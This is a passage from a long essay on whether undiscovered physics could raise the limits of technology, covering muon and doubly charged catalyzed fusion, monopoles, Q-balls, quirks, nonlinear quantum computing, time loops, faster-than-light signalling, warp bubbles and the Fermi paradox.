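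Rivat's problem makes little difference to engineering, which needs accurate predictions but not a true picture of fields. Ruetsche's is more serious because it applies to predictions too. The best answer to her doubt about Carroll's first step is experimental. Physicists have tested quantum mechanics, relativity and locality separately, with great precision, and found no failure. Any successor theory has to reproduce those results. To matter for engineering, it would have to break one of these principles in ordinary matter by a large enough amount, and in a way that all these tests have missed.

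### Knowing the laws without knowing what they permit

Carroll compares the state of physics to knowing the rules of chess without being a grandmaster. In 2010, one of his examples of something physicists did not fully understand, despite knowing the underlying laws, was high-temperature superconductivity. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, which would be very useful in power lines and magnets if it did not have to be so cold.

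Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in mercury in 1911, at about 4 kelvin. By the late 1920s physicists had the equations for electrons and nuclei that govern it, but no one explained how it works until 1957. That year John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer showed that vibrations of the crystal make electrons attract each other slightly, so that they pair up and move together. Their explanation led many physicists to believe that superconductivity could not occur much above 30 kelvin.

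In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found signs of superconductivity at around 35 kelvin in a ceramic containing copper, a type of material that normally conducts badly. Within a year other groups had made a related ceramic that superconducted at 93 kelvin, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. Nobody had predicted this from the known laws of physics, and in 2010 physicists still had no agreed explanation.

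The obstacle is the amount of calculation. In a simple model of such a ceramic, each site in the crystal can be in one of four states (empty, one spin-up electron, one spin-down electron, or two electrons). A patch of 100 sites has 4^100 possible arrangements, or about 10^60, and a full quantum description assigns a number to each. Physicists have to approximate, and the approximations are least reliable when electrons strongly affect one another, as they do in these ceramics.

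A reader of the 2010 post, citing Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*, suggested that the new concepts needed for such materials should also be called "new physics". In that sense, ordinary matter still holds plenty of new physics, and some of it will expand what engineers think is possible. But the limit set by known physics already includes these discoveries. The old ceiling of 30 kelvin was a mistake about what the known laws allow, and experimenters exceeded it with compounds of copper and oxygen made in a furnace.

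## Undiscovered particles that could be useful

A new superconductor is only a new arrangement of known particles, whereas an undiscovered particle might do things that no arrangement of atoms can. But new particles have not been much use for a long time. Carroll suggests that the last fundamental discovery put to technological use was arguably the pion, which physicists found in cosmic rays in 1947. Pions deposit much of their energy where they stop, and from the 1970s to the 1990s several laboratories used beams of them to treat hundreds of cancer patients. Carroll expects that any particles not yet discovered will be too short-lived or interact too weakly to be useful.

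The record since 1947 supports him. The Higgs boson, discovered in 2012, lasts about 10^-22 seconds. Neutrinos last indefinitely but pass through almost everything. *Quirks and strings attached as the ultimate communication and acceleration devices* (Nussinov, 2014) mentions proposals to survey the inside of the Earth with neutrino beams, but none has been carried out so far.

But Carroll's expectation doesn't follow from his argument about everyday matter, which covers only the particles in that matter. People might be able to manufacture other particles. Plutonium was almost absent from the Earth until the 1940s, and governments now own hundreds of tonnes of it. A new particle too heavy for the LEP collider to make could carry electric charge and interact with atoms as strongly as an electron does.

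### What would make a particle useful

Nussinov asks what properties would make a new particle useful. It would have to last long enough to use, and accelerators would have to be able to make it, unless people could collect it from cosmic rays or elsewhere. It would have to respond to ordinary matter or to electric and magnetic fields so that people could control it. People would also need enough of it. Accelerators usually make only a handful of any new particle, whereas a gram of hydrogen contains 6 × 10^23 atoms.

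The first requirement is hard to meet because a heavy particle normally decays into lighter ones almost at once unless a conservation law prevents it. The electron is stable because electric charge is conserved and no lighter charged particle exists for it to decay into.

For a particle that releases energy by setting off reactions, these requirements combine into a budget. Suppose each reaction takes a time t and has a probability ω of putting the particle out of action. If the particle's average lifetime is τ, it also has a chance of about t/τ of decaying during each reaction. It will therefore set off about

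n = 1 / (ω + t/τ)

reactions. If each releases an energy q, the particle repays its cost C only if nq is greater than C.

### Why muons fall short

Muons come close enough to meeting this condition that physicists have studied them as an energy source for decades. Atomic nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, so fusion reactors have to heat them to around 100 million degrees before they collide hard enough to fuse. Muons can make nuclei fuse without this heat. A muon has the same charge as an electron but is 207 times heavier, so it orbits about 200 times closer to a nucleus. If a muon replaces an electron in a molecule of deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, it pulls the nuclei about 200 times closer together. They then fuse in around a trillionth of a second, even in a cold liquid, and the muon is usually released and can trigger another fusion.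 The British physicist Charles Frank thought of this in 1947, as a possible alternative explanation for the tracks that revealed the pion.

Each fusion makes a helium nucleus and a neutron and releases 17.6 million electronvolts. The time from one fusion to the next, t, is roughly 10^-8 seconds, mostly because the muon has to form a new molecule. A muon's average lifetime, τ, is 2.2 × 10^-6 seconds, so t/τ is about 0.0045.

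The muon also sticks to the helium in about one fusion in a hundred. Helium has a charge of +2 and the muon −1, so together they have a charge of +1 and repel other nuclei. Collisions knock some of these muons loose, which lowers ω to about 0.005. The formula then gives about 105 fusions per muon, or 1.8 billion electronvolts. Experiments at Los Alamos in the 1980s reached about 150 fusions per muon, or 2.6 billion electronvolts.

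Making a muon takes far more energy than the fusions it catalyzes release. Akhmedov (2022), in *Nuclear Fusion Catalyzed by Doubly Charged Scalars*, puts the yield per muon at 100 fusions and 1.7 billion electronvolts, and says that producing and handling a muon takes at least five times as much energy, or 8.5 billion electronvolts. Even the Los Alamos yield is less than a third of this, and some of that energy would be lost in turning heat back into electricity for the accelerator.

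Solving only one of the two problems would not be enough. A muon that never stuck to helium would catalyze about 220 fusions before it decayed, and one that never decayed would catalyze about 200 before it stuck. Either would yield less than 4 billion electronvolts. A stable, heavier particle with a single negative charge would also stick to helium. A neutron beam might knock it loose, but Akhmedov cites a calculation that the beam would have to be about a billion times more intense than those from the most powerful reactors.

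### A catalyst with two negative charges

A particle with a charge of −2 would largely avoid the sticking problem, because it would exactly cancel the charge of a helium nucleus. Akhmedov worked out what such a particle, X, would do in liquid deuterium:

1. X slows down within about 10^-10 seconds and captures a deuterium nucleus, which has a charge of +1. The pair is still negative, so it attracts a second nucleus.
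2. The two nuclei orbit X at a distance of about 7 × 10^-15 metres, which is not much more than their own size. They fuse almost at once, into helium or tritium. About three times in four, X is soon free to start again.
3. Otherwise X stays attached to a nucleus of tritium or helium-3, a light form of helium. This can still pick up another deuterium nucleus and fuse with it to make ordinary helium, helium-4. X then escapes about 95% of the time.
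4. If X sticks to the helium-4, they pick up yet another deuterium nucleus and fuse to make lithium-6. X nearly always escapes, but about twice in a hundred million times it sticks. Lithium has a charge of +3, so the combination is positive and X can do no more.

About 1.4% of cycles reach the lithium step, so the chance of losing X in any one cycle is 0.014 × 2 × 10^-8, or 2.8 × 10^-10. On average, X therefore completes about 3.5 billion cycles before it sticks. It releases about 10 millijoules in total, which is enough to lift an apple by a centimetre and over 20 million times what a muon releases.

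The doubtful step is X's escape from helium. Helium attached to X is electrically neutral, so it binds another deuterium nucleus only weakly. Akhmedov found no binding at all with a simple approximation. He relies instead on general results about systems of three charged particles, which imply that the nucleus does bind, but only barely. If it doesn't, fusion would have to happen in passing collisions, and he expects that to be at least a billion times slower than fusion between bound nuclei. He calls for a better calculation of the binding.

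If the mechanism works, 3.5 billion cycles take up to about 100 seconds, so each X supplies around a tenth of a milliwatt. A one-gigawatt power station would need about 10^13 of them. If each had a mass of 10^12 electronvolts (1 TeV), together they would weigh about 20 billionths of a gram.

### Making or mining the catalyst

Making twenty billionths of a gram would take an enormous amount of energy. Akhmedov estimates that, for a mass of about 1 TeV, the cross-section for making an X slow enough to use is about one femtobarn, which corresponds to roughly one proton collision in 10^14. At the Large Hadron Collider's energy of 13.6 TeV per collision, each X would take about 200 million joules to make and would produce a hundredth of a joule before it sticks.

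X would therefore have to be reused more than ten billion times. In theory, an accelerator could free the stuck particles by firing them at a target to strip off the lithium, which would take about a billionth of the energy that X goes on to produce. But at 100 seconds a round, ten billion rounds take about 30,000 years, which is the minimum lifetime that Akhmedov gives for a useful X. It would also take that long to recover the energy spent on making X. Making the first 10^13 particles would take more energy than the world uses in three years. X could be a practical energy source only if someone found a way to make it with far less energy.

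If X is completely stable, some might be left over from the Big Bang, attached to ordinary nuclei. An X attached to a carbon nucleus would cancel two of its six positive charges, so the atom would behave chemically like beryllium but weigh about a hundred times as much. Vaporising granite to extract such atoms would break even, even without recycling, if each gram of granite contained about two million of them.

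Physicists have searched for unusually heavy atoms, especially heavy hydrogen in water. X would produce this heavy hydrogen by attaching to lithium. For masses up to 1.2 TeV, the searches have ruled out more than about one such atom per 10^28 hydrogen atoms. The limits for heavier particles are much weaker. *Long-lived doubly charged scalars in the left-right symmetric model* (Akhmedov, Dev and colleagues, 2024) concludes that useful amounts could still exist if X is heavier than 1.2 TeV.

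However, if the early universe was ever hot enough to make X freely, so many X particles would have survived that searches should have found them. Akhmedov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the universe was never that hot after inflation, its early burst of rapid expansion. But X would then be rare. The amount left would have to be small enough for searches to have missed it and large enough to be worth mining, and the theory gives no particular reason to expect that.

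### Whether such a particle exists

Several extensions of the Standard Model include doubly charged particles, but in most of them the particles decay quickly. Akhmedov and colleagues found a theory in which one such particle, X, could last. The known weak force acts only on particles with a property called left-handedness, and their theory adds a right-handed version of the force that appears only at very high energies. They assume a symmetry that stops X from decaying directly into electrons or similar particles. X can then decay only through the W particle of the right-handed force. If this W is about ten million times heavier than X, X's lifetime is longer than the current age of the universe.

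Keeping X so much lighter than the rest of the theory takes some fine-tuning. If the right-handed force appears at 10,000 TeV, parts of the theory have to cancel to about one part in 10,000 to leave X with a mass of around 1 TeV. The paper calls this tuning mild. But the 30,000-year lifetime requires a scale of at least 400,000 TeV, and the unwanted contribution grows with the square of the scale, so the cancellation would have to be over a thousand times more exact.

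Colliders have so far found no such particle. Akhmedov and colleagues used data from ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, to derive a minimum mass of 0.7 TeV. *Hunting long-lived doubly charged scalars at the HL-LHC* (Bhattacherjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum at about 1 TeV for particles that live long enough to cross the detector. Each increase in the minimum mass also raises the minimum energy needed to produce X.

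For a few years there was a possible sign of X. In 2022 the ATLAS team reported seven tracks along which particles had knocked unusually many electrons out of the detector's atoms. The team had expected 0.7 such tracks from ordinary causes. The excess had a significance of 3.3 sigma after allowing for the range of masses searched. A particle knocks out more electrons if it is slow or has a large charge. Timing measurements suggested that these particles moved at almost the speed of light, so a double charge was an attractive explanation. Akhmedov and colleagues showed that X could have made the tracks if it came from the decay of an undiscovered neutral particle with a mass between 2.2 and 3.1 TeV.

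Later searches have not supported this. The CMS Collaboration (2024), in *Search for heavy long-lived charged particles with large ionization energy loss*, used the collider's other large detector to test a similar scenario, in which a particle of about 5 TeV decays into two doubly charged ones, and found no significant excess. Their upper limit on how often this happens is less than half the lowest rate that Akhmedov and colleagues needed, although the two scenarios are not identical.

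The ATLAS Collaboration then repeated the search with better timing in *Search for long-lived charged particles using large specific ionisation loss* (2025) and confirmed that the seven tracks did not come from heavy, slow particles. This doesn't rule out X, because the new search did not cover fast particles with a double charge. The CMS Collaboration's *Search for heavy long-lived charged particles with level-1 trigger scouting data* (2026) covers even slower particles and again only sets limits. Nobody knows what made the seven tracks, but chance or an underestimated background now seems more likely than a new particle.

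### Monopoles that destroy protons

Fusion releases less than 1% of the energy in matter. A magnetic monopole might release nearly all of it. Every known magnet has both a north and a south pole, but a monopole would have only one. Grand unified theories, in which the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces are aspects of a single force, predict that monopoles can exist. Nussinov gives their likely mass as about 10^14 TeV, or a fifth of a millionth of a gram, which is enormous for a particle.

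In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan independently showed that such a monopole could make protons decay. At its centre the forces are still unified, so quarks can turn into lighter particles such as positrons. The centre is far smaller than a proton, but the magnetic field steers quarks towards it, which makes the reaction much more likely than the centre's size would suggest. The proton can turn into a positron and one or more pions, while the monopole survives and can destroy another proton. Nearly all the proton's mass becomes usable energy, apart from any share that neutrinos carry away.

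The rate of this process is very uncertain. If it is typical of the strong force, a monopole in water would destroy about 20 million protons and neutrons a second and produce about 3 milliwatts. A one-gigawatt power station would then need a few hundred billion monopoles.

Making monopoles is hopeless with anything like present accelerators. The Large Hadron Collider would need about ten trillion times more energy per collision, and Nussinov adds that even with enough energy, the chance of a collision producing a monopole is exponentially small. The alternative is to collect any that survive from the Big Bang. The MACRO detector, which ran under an Italian mountain in the 1990s, found none, so at most a few hundred can pass through each square kilometre per year. The limit is much stricter for monopoles that destroy protons, because they would build up inside neutron stars and make the stars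 hotter than astronomers observe. Monopoles this heavy would also usually go straight through the Earth, so we could detect one without being able to catch it.

### Q-balls as a power plant

In their 1997 paper *New Physics in a Nutshell, or Q-ball as a Power Plant*, Gia Dvali, Alexander Kusenko and Mikhail Shaposhnikov proposed another way to release nearly all the energy in matter. A Q-ball is a lump of a field that holds together because its contents would have more energy apart. The proposal depends on supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has an undiscovered partner. The partners of quarks could form Q-balls that carry baryon number, the quantity that counts protons and neutrons.

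In some versions of supersymmetry, a Q-ball with baryon number Q has a mass of about

M = 6mQ^(3/4),

where m is the energy at which supersymmetry appears, perhaps 1 TeV. The mass per unit of baryon number is M/Q, or 6m/Q^(1/4), so it falls as the Q-ball grows. Once Q is above about 10^15, it is less than the mass of a proton. The Q-ball can then absorb protons and neutrons and release the difference in mass as energy, mainly in the form of pions. If Q is 10^24, the Q-ball weighs about a hundredth of a gram and releases over 99% of the mass of whatever it absorbs. Unlike a monopole, it does not destroy baryon number but stores it.

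Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have found no sign of supersymmetry. The ATLAS Collaboration excluded long-lived partners of the gluon, the particle that carries the strong force, up to masses of about 2.3 TeV. Heavier partners could still exist, but no accelerator could assemble 10^15 of them into a ball. Large Q-balls might have formed in the early universe and could even be the dark matter. But if Q-balls lighter than about a hundredth of a gram made up all of it, enough would cross the Earth for detectors like MACRO to have recorded some. Heavier ones would be rarer, and at a typical speed of 300 kilometres per second they would be very hard to stop.

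### Quirks and their strings

Most of these proposals need vast numbers of particles or an extremely heavy one. Nussinov describes a case in which a single pair of hypothetical particles called quirks would be enough. Quirks are subject to an additional force, similar to the strong force. When two ordinary quarks move apart, a string of field forms between them, and it soon breaks because its energy creates a new quark and antiquark. The string between a quirk and an antiquirk could break this way only by creating another pair of quirks. If quirks are very heavy and the new force is weak, the chance of this is about exp(−10^22), so in practice the string can stretch to any length.

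He considers strings that would pull with a force of between 3 × 10^-12 and 3 × 10^-8 newtons. Even the strongest would take only about 12 joules to stretch from the Earth to the Moon, and would not pull a quirk out of a crystal that had captured it. Someone could put the two quirks in separate crystals, vibrate one crystal, and detect the vibrations when they reached the other. The signal would travel at the speed of light and, unlike a radio signal, would not spread out and weaken with distance. It could go straight through the Earth and reach the opposite side in about two-thirds of the time that radio takes to go around. He estimates that all but the weakest strings could carry about a million bits per second over a distance of one light year.

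The string could also work as a particle accelerator. If somebody released the quirks when the crystals were as far apart as the width of the Earth, the quirks would collide with an energy of 100 to a million TeV, compared with 13.6 TeV at the Large Hadron Collider. That energy would come from whoever pulled the crystals apart, so the string would not be a source of energy.

In 2014 Nussinov inferred from the collider's results that quirks must have masses of at least 0.5 TeV. He warned that its detectors might miss quirks because they select events that look like better-motivated particles. He called quirks "why not?" particles because no problem in physics requires them. Users would also have to find a pair, which might have come to rest in 100 metres of rock, and separate the two without losing either. A crystal also vibrates so differently from the string that most of the signal might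 reflect instead of passing between them. Cosmic rays could create other strings that cut the line, but he calculated that a strong line a light year long would survive for many years.

### Comparison with what known physics offers

Quirks would provide a kind of communication that known physics does not, though it would be no faster than light. The particles proposed for energy production would mostly make known possibilities easier. A catalyst like X would let deuterium fuse while cold, but it would get no more energy out of the fuel than a hot reactor could, and the reaction would still produce neutrons that need shielding. By either method, the deuterium in the oceans could supply the world's present energy use for billions of years.

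Monopoles and Q-balls would release about 300 times as much energy per kilogram as fusion, from almost any material. That is close to the limit set by E = mc², which known physics offers no practical way to approach. Nussinov also mentions small black holes as a clean source of energy. A black hole with a mass of a billion tonnes would radiate several gigawatts if Hawking's calculation is right, but nobody knows how to make or find one.

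The extra energy would make little difference on Earth, where fusion fuel is already plentiful, but it would matter much more to a starship. Even an ideal fusion rocket would have to be mostly fuel to reach a tenth of the speed of light. A rocket that turned all its fuel into light and sent that light out behind it could reach the same speed with fuel equal to only about a tenth of its empty mass.

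## Changes to the laws that would permit faster travel or computation

Quirks, monopoles and Q-balls would all obey relativity, quantum mechanics and conservation of energy. If one of these principles failed, the limits of achievable technology could be far higher.

| Principle that would have to fail | What its failure could permit |
|---|---|
| Quantum states evolve linearly | Quick answers to a huge class of search problems |
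| Nothing can return to its own past | Quick answers to even harder problems |
| No signal travels faster than light | Conversations between stars without years of delay |
| Large amounts of negative energy cannot exist | Faster-than-light travel in a bubble of moving space |
| The laws are the same at all times | Energy from nothing |
| The laws are the same in all places | Engines that need no propellant |

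### What quantum computers can speed up

Quantum computers use only known physics. The state of a machine with n quantum bits, or qubits, is a list of 2^n numbers called amplitudes, one for each string of n ordinary bits. A measurement gives only one of these strings, with a probability that depends on its amplitude, so the machine can't simply try all 2^n answers and output the right one. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way to do this for factoring large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. Quantum computers should also be good at simulating molecules and materials, perhaps including the ceramic superconductors that ordinary computers can't simulate well.

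Quantum computers help much less with blind search. Suppose a lock has 100 switches, only one of the 2^100 (about 10^30) settings opens it, and the only way to learn anything about a setting is to try it. An ordinary computer making a billion tries a second could take 40 trillion years to open it. Lov Grover's quantum algorithm needs about the square root of that number of tries, or 10^15, which would take under two weeks at the same speed. But with 200 switches, Grover's algorithm would also take trillions of years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) that no quantum algorithm can do better on a lock like this.

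Most practical search problems contain more clues than the lock does. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n², rather than like 2^n. P is the class of problems it can also solve in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are *NP-complete*, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. One example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Most experts doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that they can't.

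### Searching with nonlinear quantum mechanics

Grover's algorithm can't be improved because quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that each part of a superposition evolves independently of the others. The no-cloning theorem relies on the same property. In *Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems* (1998), Abrams and Lloyd worked out what a computer could do if quantum mechanics were slightly nonlinear.

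Their method is easiest to follow on a lock with three switches that opens only at the setting 101.

1. The computer puts three qubits into an equal combination of all eight settings. It adds a fourth qubit, the flag, which starts at 0.
2. It checks the lock once, for the whole combination. The flag becomes 1 in the part of the combination with the setting 101 and stays 0 in the other seven. Measuring the flag now would give 1 only one time in eight.
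3. A nonlinear gate pairs up settings that differ only in the first switch, such as 001 and 101. If the flag is 1 for either member of a pair, the gate makes it 1 for both. The flag is now 1 for 001 and 101.
4. The gate does the same for the second switch, so the flag is 1 for 001, 011, 101 and 111.
5. After the third switch, the flag is 1 for all eight settings, and a measurement is certain to give 1. If no setting opened the lock, the flag would still be 0.

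The number of flagged settings doubles each round, so 100 switches take 100 rounds. That only shows that a solution exists. To find it, the computer can fix the first switch at 0 and run the search again to learn whether that switch should be 0 or 1. It then does the same for each of the other switches, which brings the total to about 5,000 rounds.

A linear gate could not carry out step 3. The gate has to produce the same final state whichever member of the pair starts with the flag at 1, and the known laws of motion never turn two different states into one. Landauer's limit rests on the same fact.

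Abrams and Lloyd themselves think quantum mechanics is exactly linear, and experiments support them. In 1989 physicists in Colorado looked for a nonlinear effect in beryllium ions and found that it could account for at most four parts in 10^27 of the energy that binds each particle in the nucleus. An effect of that size would take about two days to change an ion's state noticeably. Even with a gate that slow, the calculation would take less time than trying every setting of the 100-switch lock, if errors did not ruin it first. Aaronson doubts that such a machine could work despite errors, because a gate that magnifies a tiny chance of success can magnify a tiny mistake just as quickly.

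Most nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics would also allow signals faster than light. David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed one in 2022 that would not, but experiments have so far found no sign of it.

### Computing with a loop in time

A *closed timelike curve* is a path through space and time that returns to the moment it started from. Some solutions to the equations of general relativity contain such paths, including one Kurt Gödel found in 1949 for a rotating universe unlike ours.

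A time loop would make searching trivial. Suppose a computer inside the loop receives a number from 0 to 7 and tries it as a setting of the three-switch lock. If the setting opens the lock, the computer sends the number back unchanged. Otherwise it adds one, with 7 going back to 0, and sends back the result. David Deutsch proposed that whatever comes out of a loop must be the same as what went in. Only 5 (101 in binary), which opens the lock, satisfies this rule, so the computer must receive 5 even though nobody searched for it.

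Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, proved that under Deutsch's rule a computer with a time loop could quickly solve every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems an ordinary computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took, such as playing the board game Hex perfectly on a board of any size. A quantum computer with a time loop could do no more than an ordinary computer with one. Under other theories of time travel, a computer with a loop would be somewhat less powerful but could still solve NP-complete problems quickly.

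Nobody has observed a closed timelike curve. Stephen Hawking conjectured in 1992 that the laws of physics prevent them, perhaps because quantum effects would build up and destroy any such curve as it formed. Physicists have not proved this, because a proof depends on a quantum theory of gravity, which they do not yet have.

### Hardness as a law of physics

Aaronson proposes treating the difficulty of NP-complete problems as a physical principle. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) states it as "There is no physical means to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time." This is stronger than the mathematical claim that P and NP are different, because it covers every machine the laws of nature allow. If the principle is true, quantum mechanics has no nonlinear corrections and there are no closed timelike curves.

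Aaronson's evidence is that proposed ways around the difficulty keep failing. One is to leave a computer running on Earth, fly away at nearly the speed of light, and return after a short trip, when centuries have passed on Earth and the answer is ready. But each doubling of the computer's time requires about twice as much energy for the spaceship. Another is a machine that completes each step in half the time of the one before. Within 150 steps, the time per step would fall to 5 × 10^-44 seconds, where present ideas of time probably stop making sense. He also tested a claim that soap film stretched between pegs always forms the shortest network connecting them, which is very hard to compute. Using two glass plates and a tub of soapy water, he found that the film often formed a network that wasn't the shortest.

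Some physicists already judge new theories by the computing power they would allow. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) treats a candidate theory as implausible if it would let someone solve NP-complete problems efficiently. One objection is that the laws of physics may allow more computing power than we find plausible. *Unconventional Quantum Computing Devices* (2000) treats the power of nonlinear computers as a reason to doubt nonlinear quantum mechanics, but leaves the question to experiment.

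Factoring strengthens the objection. A computer scientist in 1980 could have declared that no physical machine can factor large numbers efficiently, and would have ruled out something that quantum mechanics allows. Aaronson replies that factoring has special structure that an algorithm can use, while a fast method for NP-complete problems would solve almost any search problem. He is probably right about that difference. But the spaceship, the shrinking steps and the soap film all failed because of known laws, while proposals that change the laws, such as the nonlinear gate and the time loop, do work in theory. The failures are therefore little evidence about what an unknown law might permit.

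### The complexity questions after 2026

Aaronson's principle would also fail, without any new physics, if mathematicians proved that P = NP. That question is still open, although AI systems have settled several related ones.

In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the *exponential time hypothesis*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of finding values that make a certain kind of logical formula true. It held that the time needed for n variables must grow like 2^(cn), for some fixed number c. OpenAI's algorithm takes a time that grows roughly like

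2^(n log log n / √(log n)),

as Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This is slower growth than the hypothesis allowed, but still much faster than any polynomial, so Aaronson's principle survives. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, such as planning the shortest tour of a list of cities. It has no practical use either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that it simply tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, and no computer could store a formula that large.

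A month later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson writes that the October result had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the VP and VNP result raised it to 96%. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that two days after the proofs appeared, he wrote that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof of P ≠ NP would apply only to ordinary computers and would leave open what a nonlinear machine could do.

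Experts also disagree about how much people would gain from solving NP-complete problems quickly. Aaronson thinks it would make us "almost like gods", because a computer could find the shortest description of any set of data, which he regards as close to understanding it. But in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow observes that few practical problems apart from code-breaking still seem to need this ability, since AI and existing software already handle so many. Both could be right, because people today mostly work on problems they have some hope of solving.

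### Why faster-than-light signals reach the past

In relativity, signals faster than light could be used to send messages to the past. Suppose a ship leaves Earth at 60% of the speed of light, and the ship and Earth each have a device that sends messages instantly. At that speed, each side measures the other's clock running at 80% of the normal rate.

1. Earth sends a question after 10 years. The ship is six light years away, and its clock reads 8 years when the question arrives.
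2. The crew answers at once. From their point of view, Earth has been moving away from the ship, so Earth's clock is the slow one. When theirs reads 8 years, Earth's reads 6.4.
3. The answer is instant by the crew's measurements, so it reaches Earth at 6.4 years, which is 3.6 years before anyone asked the question.

Any signal faster than light gives the same result if the ship is fast enough. The only way to avoid the paradox is for the device's operation to depend on one special state of motion. If messages were always instant by Earth's measurements, for example, the answer would arrive at 10 years and cause no paradox. But this would violate the founding principle of relativity, that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion.

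Physicists have tested that principle thoroughly. Modern versions of the Michelson–Morley experiment show that the speed of light is the same in every direction to better than one part in 10^17. In 2017 gravitational waves and gamma rays from two colliding neutron stars arrived less than two seconds apart after travelling for about 130 million years. In 2011 physicists in Italy timed neutrinos from CERN arriving 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have, but the main cause of the result was a loose cable. These tests cover only known particles and waves, so a new field that singles out one state of motion could still exist, but there is no evidence for one.

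### Warp bubbles

In 1994 Miguel Alcubierre, a Mexican physicist, found a way to describe faster-than-light travel within general relativity. Nothing can overtake light that is right beside it, but relativity sets no limit on how fast space itself can stretch. In Alcubierre's solution, space contracts in front of a ship and expands behind it. The separation ds between nearby events is given by

ds² = −c²dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²,

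where v is the speed of the bubble around the ship, and f is a function that equals 1 inside the bubble and 0 far outside. A ship carried along with the bubble has dx = v dt, so the bracket is zero. Its clock then runs at the same rate as clocks at home, and the crew feel no acceleration. Nothing in the formula limits v.

The difficulty lies in the material that would bend space like this. Einstein's equations give its energy density as

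−(c²v²/32πG)(ρ²/r²)(df/dr)²,

where r is the distance from the centre of the bubble and ρ the distance from the line of travel. Everything after the minus sign is positive, so the energy is negative. For a bubble with a radius of 100 metres and a wall one metre thick, travelling at the speed of light, the total is equivalent to about minus half the mass of the Sun.

Negative energy exists in tiny amounts. Between two metal plates 100 nanometres apart, quantum theory gives an energy density of about −4 joules per cubic metre, but the wall of the bubble needs around −10^42. Quantum theory also seems to limit how much negative energy can stay in one place, and for how long. In 1997 Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford calculated that these limits would require an extremely thin wall. The negative energy would then be equivalent to billions of times the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable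 universe.

Later designs have reduced the total negative energy required without removing the problem. In 1999 Chris Van Den Broeck brought it down to a few times the mass of the Sun with a bubble that is tiny on the outside and large on the inside. Erik Lentz claimed in 2021 to have a faster-than-light bubble that needed only positive energy. Jessica Santiago, Sebastian Schuster and Matt Visser replied that in any bubble of this general type, some observers would measure negative energy. In 2024 Jared Fuchs and colleagues published a bubble that avoids negative energy, but it is slower than light. It also needs more than twice the mass of Jupiter in a shell about 20 metres in radius, and they did not show how to set it moving.

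Even with enough negative energy, a crew travelling faster than light in a warp bubble could not steer it, because no signal from the ship would reach the front of the bubble. Allen Everett showed in 1996 that two such bubbles would be enough for a trip into the past if people could make them in any state of motion.

### Getting energy from nothing

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that conservation laws come from symmetries. Energy is conserved because the laws of physics do not change with time. For a particle of mass m and speed u, with a potential energy V that depends on its position x and the time t, the total energy is E = ½mu² + V. Its rate of change is

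dE/dt = u(m du/dt + ∂V/∂x) + ∂V/∂t.

Newton's second law makes the bracket zero, which leaves only ∂V/∂t. The energy can therefore change only if V itself changes with time.

If gravity were weaker on Mondays than on Tuesdays, pumping water uphill on Monday and letting it run down through a turbine on Tuesday would yield more energy than the pumping used. Laser measurements of the Moon's distance show that the strength of gravity changes by no more than about one part in 10^13 a year. Lifting a tonne of water by 100 metres takes about a million joules, so waiting a year before releasing it would gain at most a ten-millionth of a joule.

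The symmetry does fail for the universe as a whole, because space is expanding. Light from distant galaxies loses energy as it travels, and the energy doesn't go anywhere else. In 1995 the cosmologist Edward Harrison pointed out that someone could in principle collect energy from the expansion by tying a string to a distant galaxy and letting the string turn a generator as it unwound. This would use known physics, but people couldn't build it at the scale required.

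Momentum is conserved because the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so a rocket has to throw something backwards to accelerate. In 2016 NASA engineers reported that a closed copper cone full of microwaves, the EmDrive, produced 1.2 millinewtons of thrust per kilowatt without throwing anything out. That would have been about 360 times the thrust of a light beam of the same power. It would also have violated conservation of energy, because at speeds above about 830 kilometres per second the engine would have added energy to a spacecraft faster than it used it. In 2021 a team in Dresden traced the apparent thrust to heat that distorted the mounting.

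### The silence of the sky

If faster-than-light travel were practical, another civilization might have discovered it long ago and come here. The physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have asked in 1950 where everybody was. His question is puzzling even without new physics, because probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross our Galaxy in 10 million years, less than a thousandth of its age. Faster-than-light travel would make it harder to answer, since visitors could also come from hundreds of billions of other galaxies.

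How strongly the silence counts as evidence against faster-than-light travel depends on how common civilisations are. If N is the average number expected to have reached us by now, and each arrives independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−N). If N is 0.001 for our own Galaxy and only our Galaxy is within reach, the silence is unsurprising. If faster-than-light travel puts a hundred billion such galaxies within reach, N rises to 100 million and silence is practically impossible. But if N is only 10^-12 per galaxy, the total is 0.1, and the chance of silence is about 90% even with faster-than-light travel.

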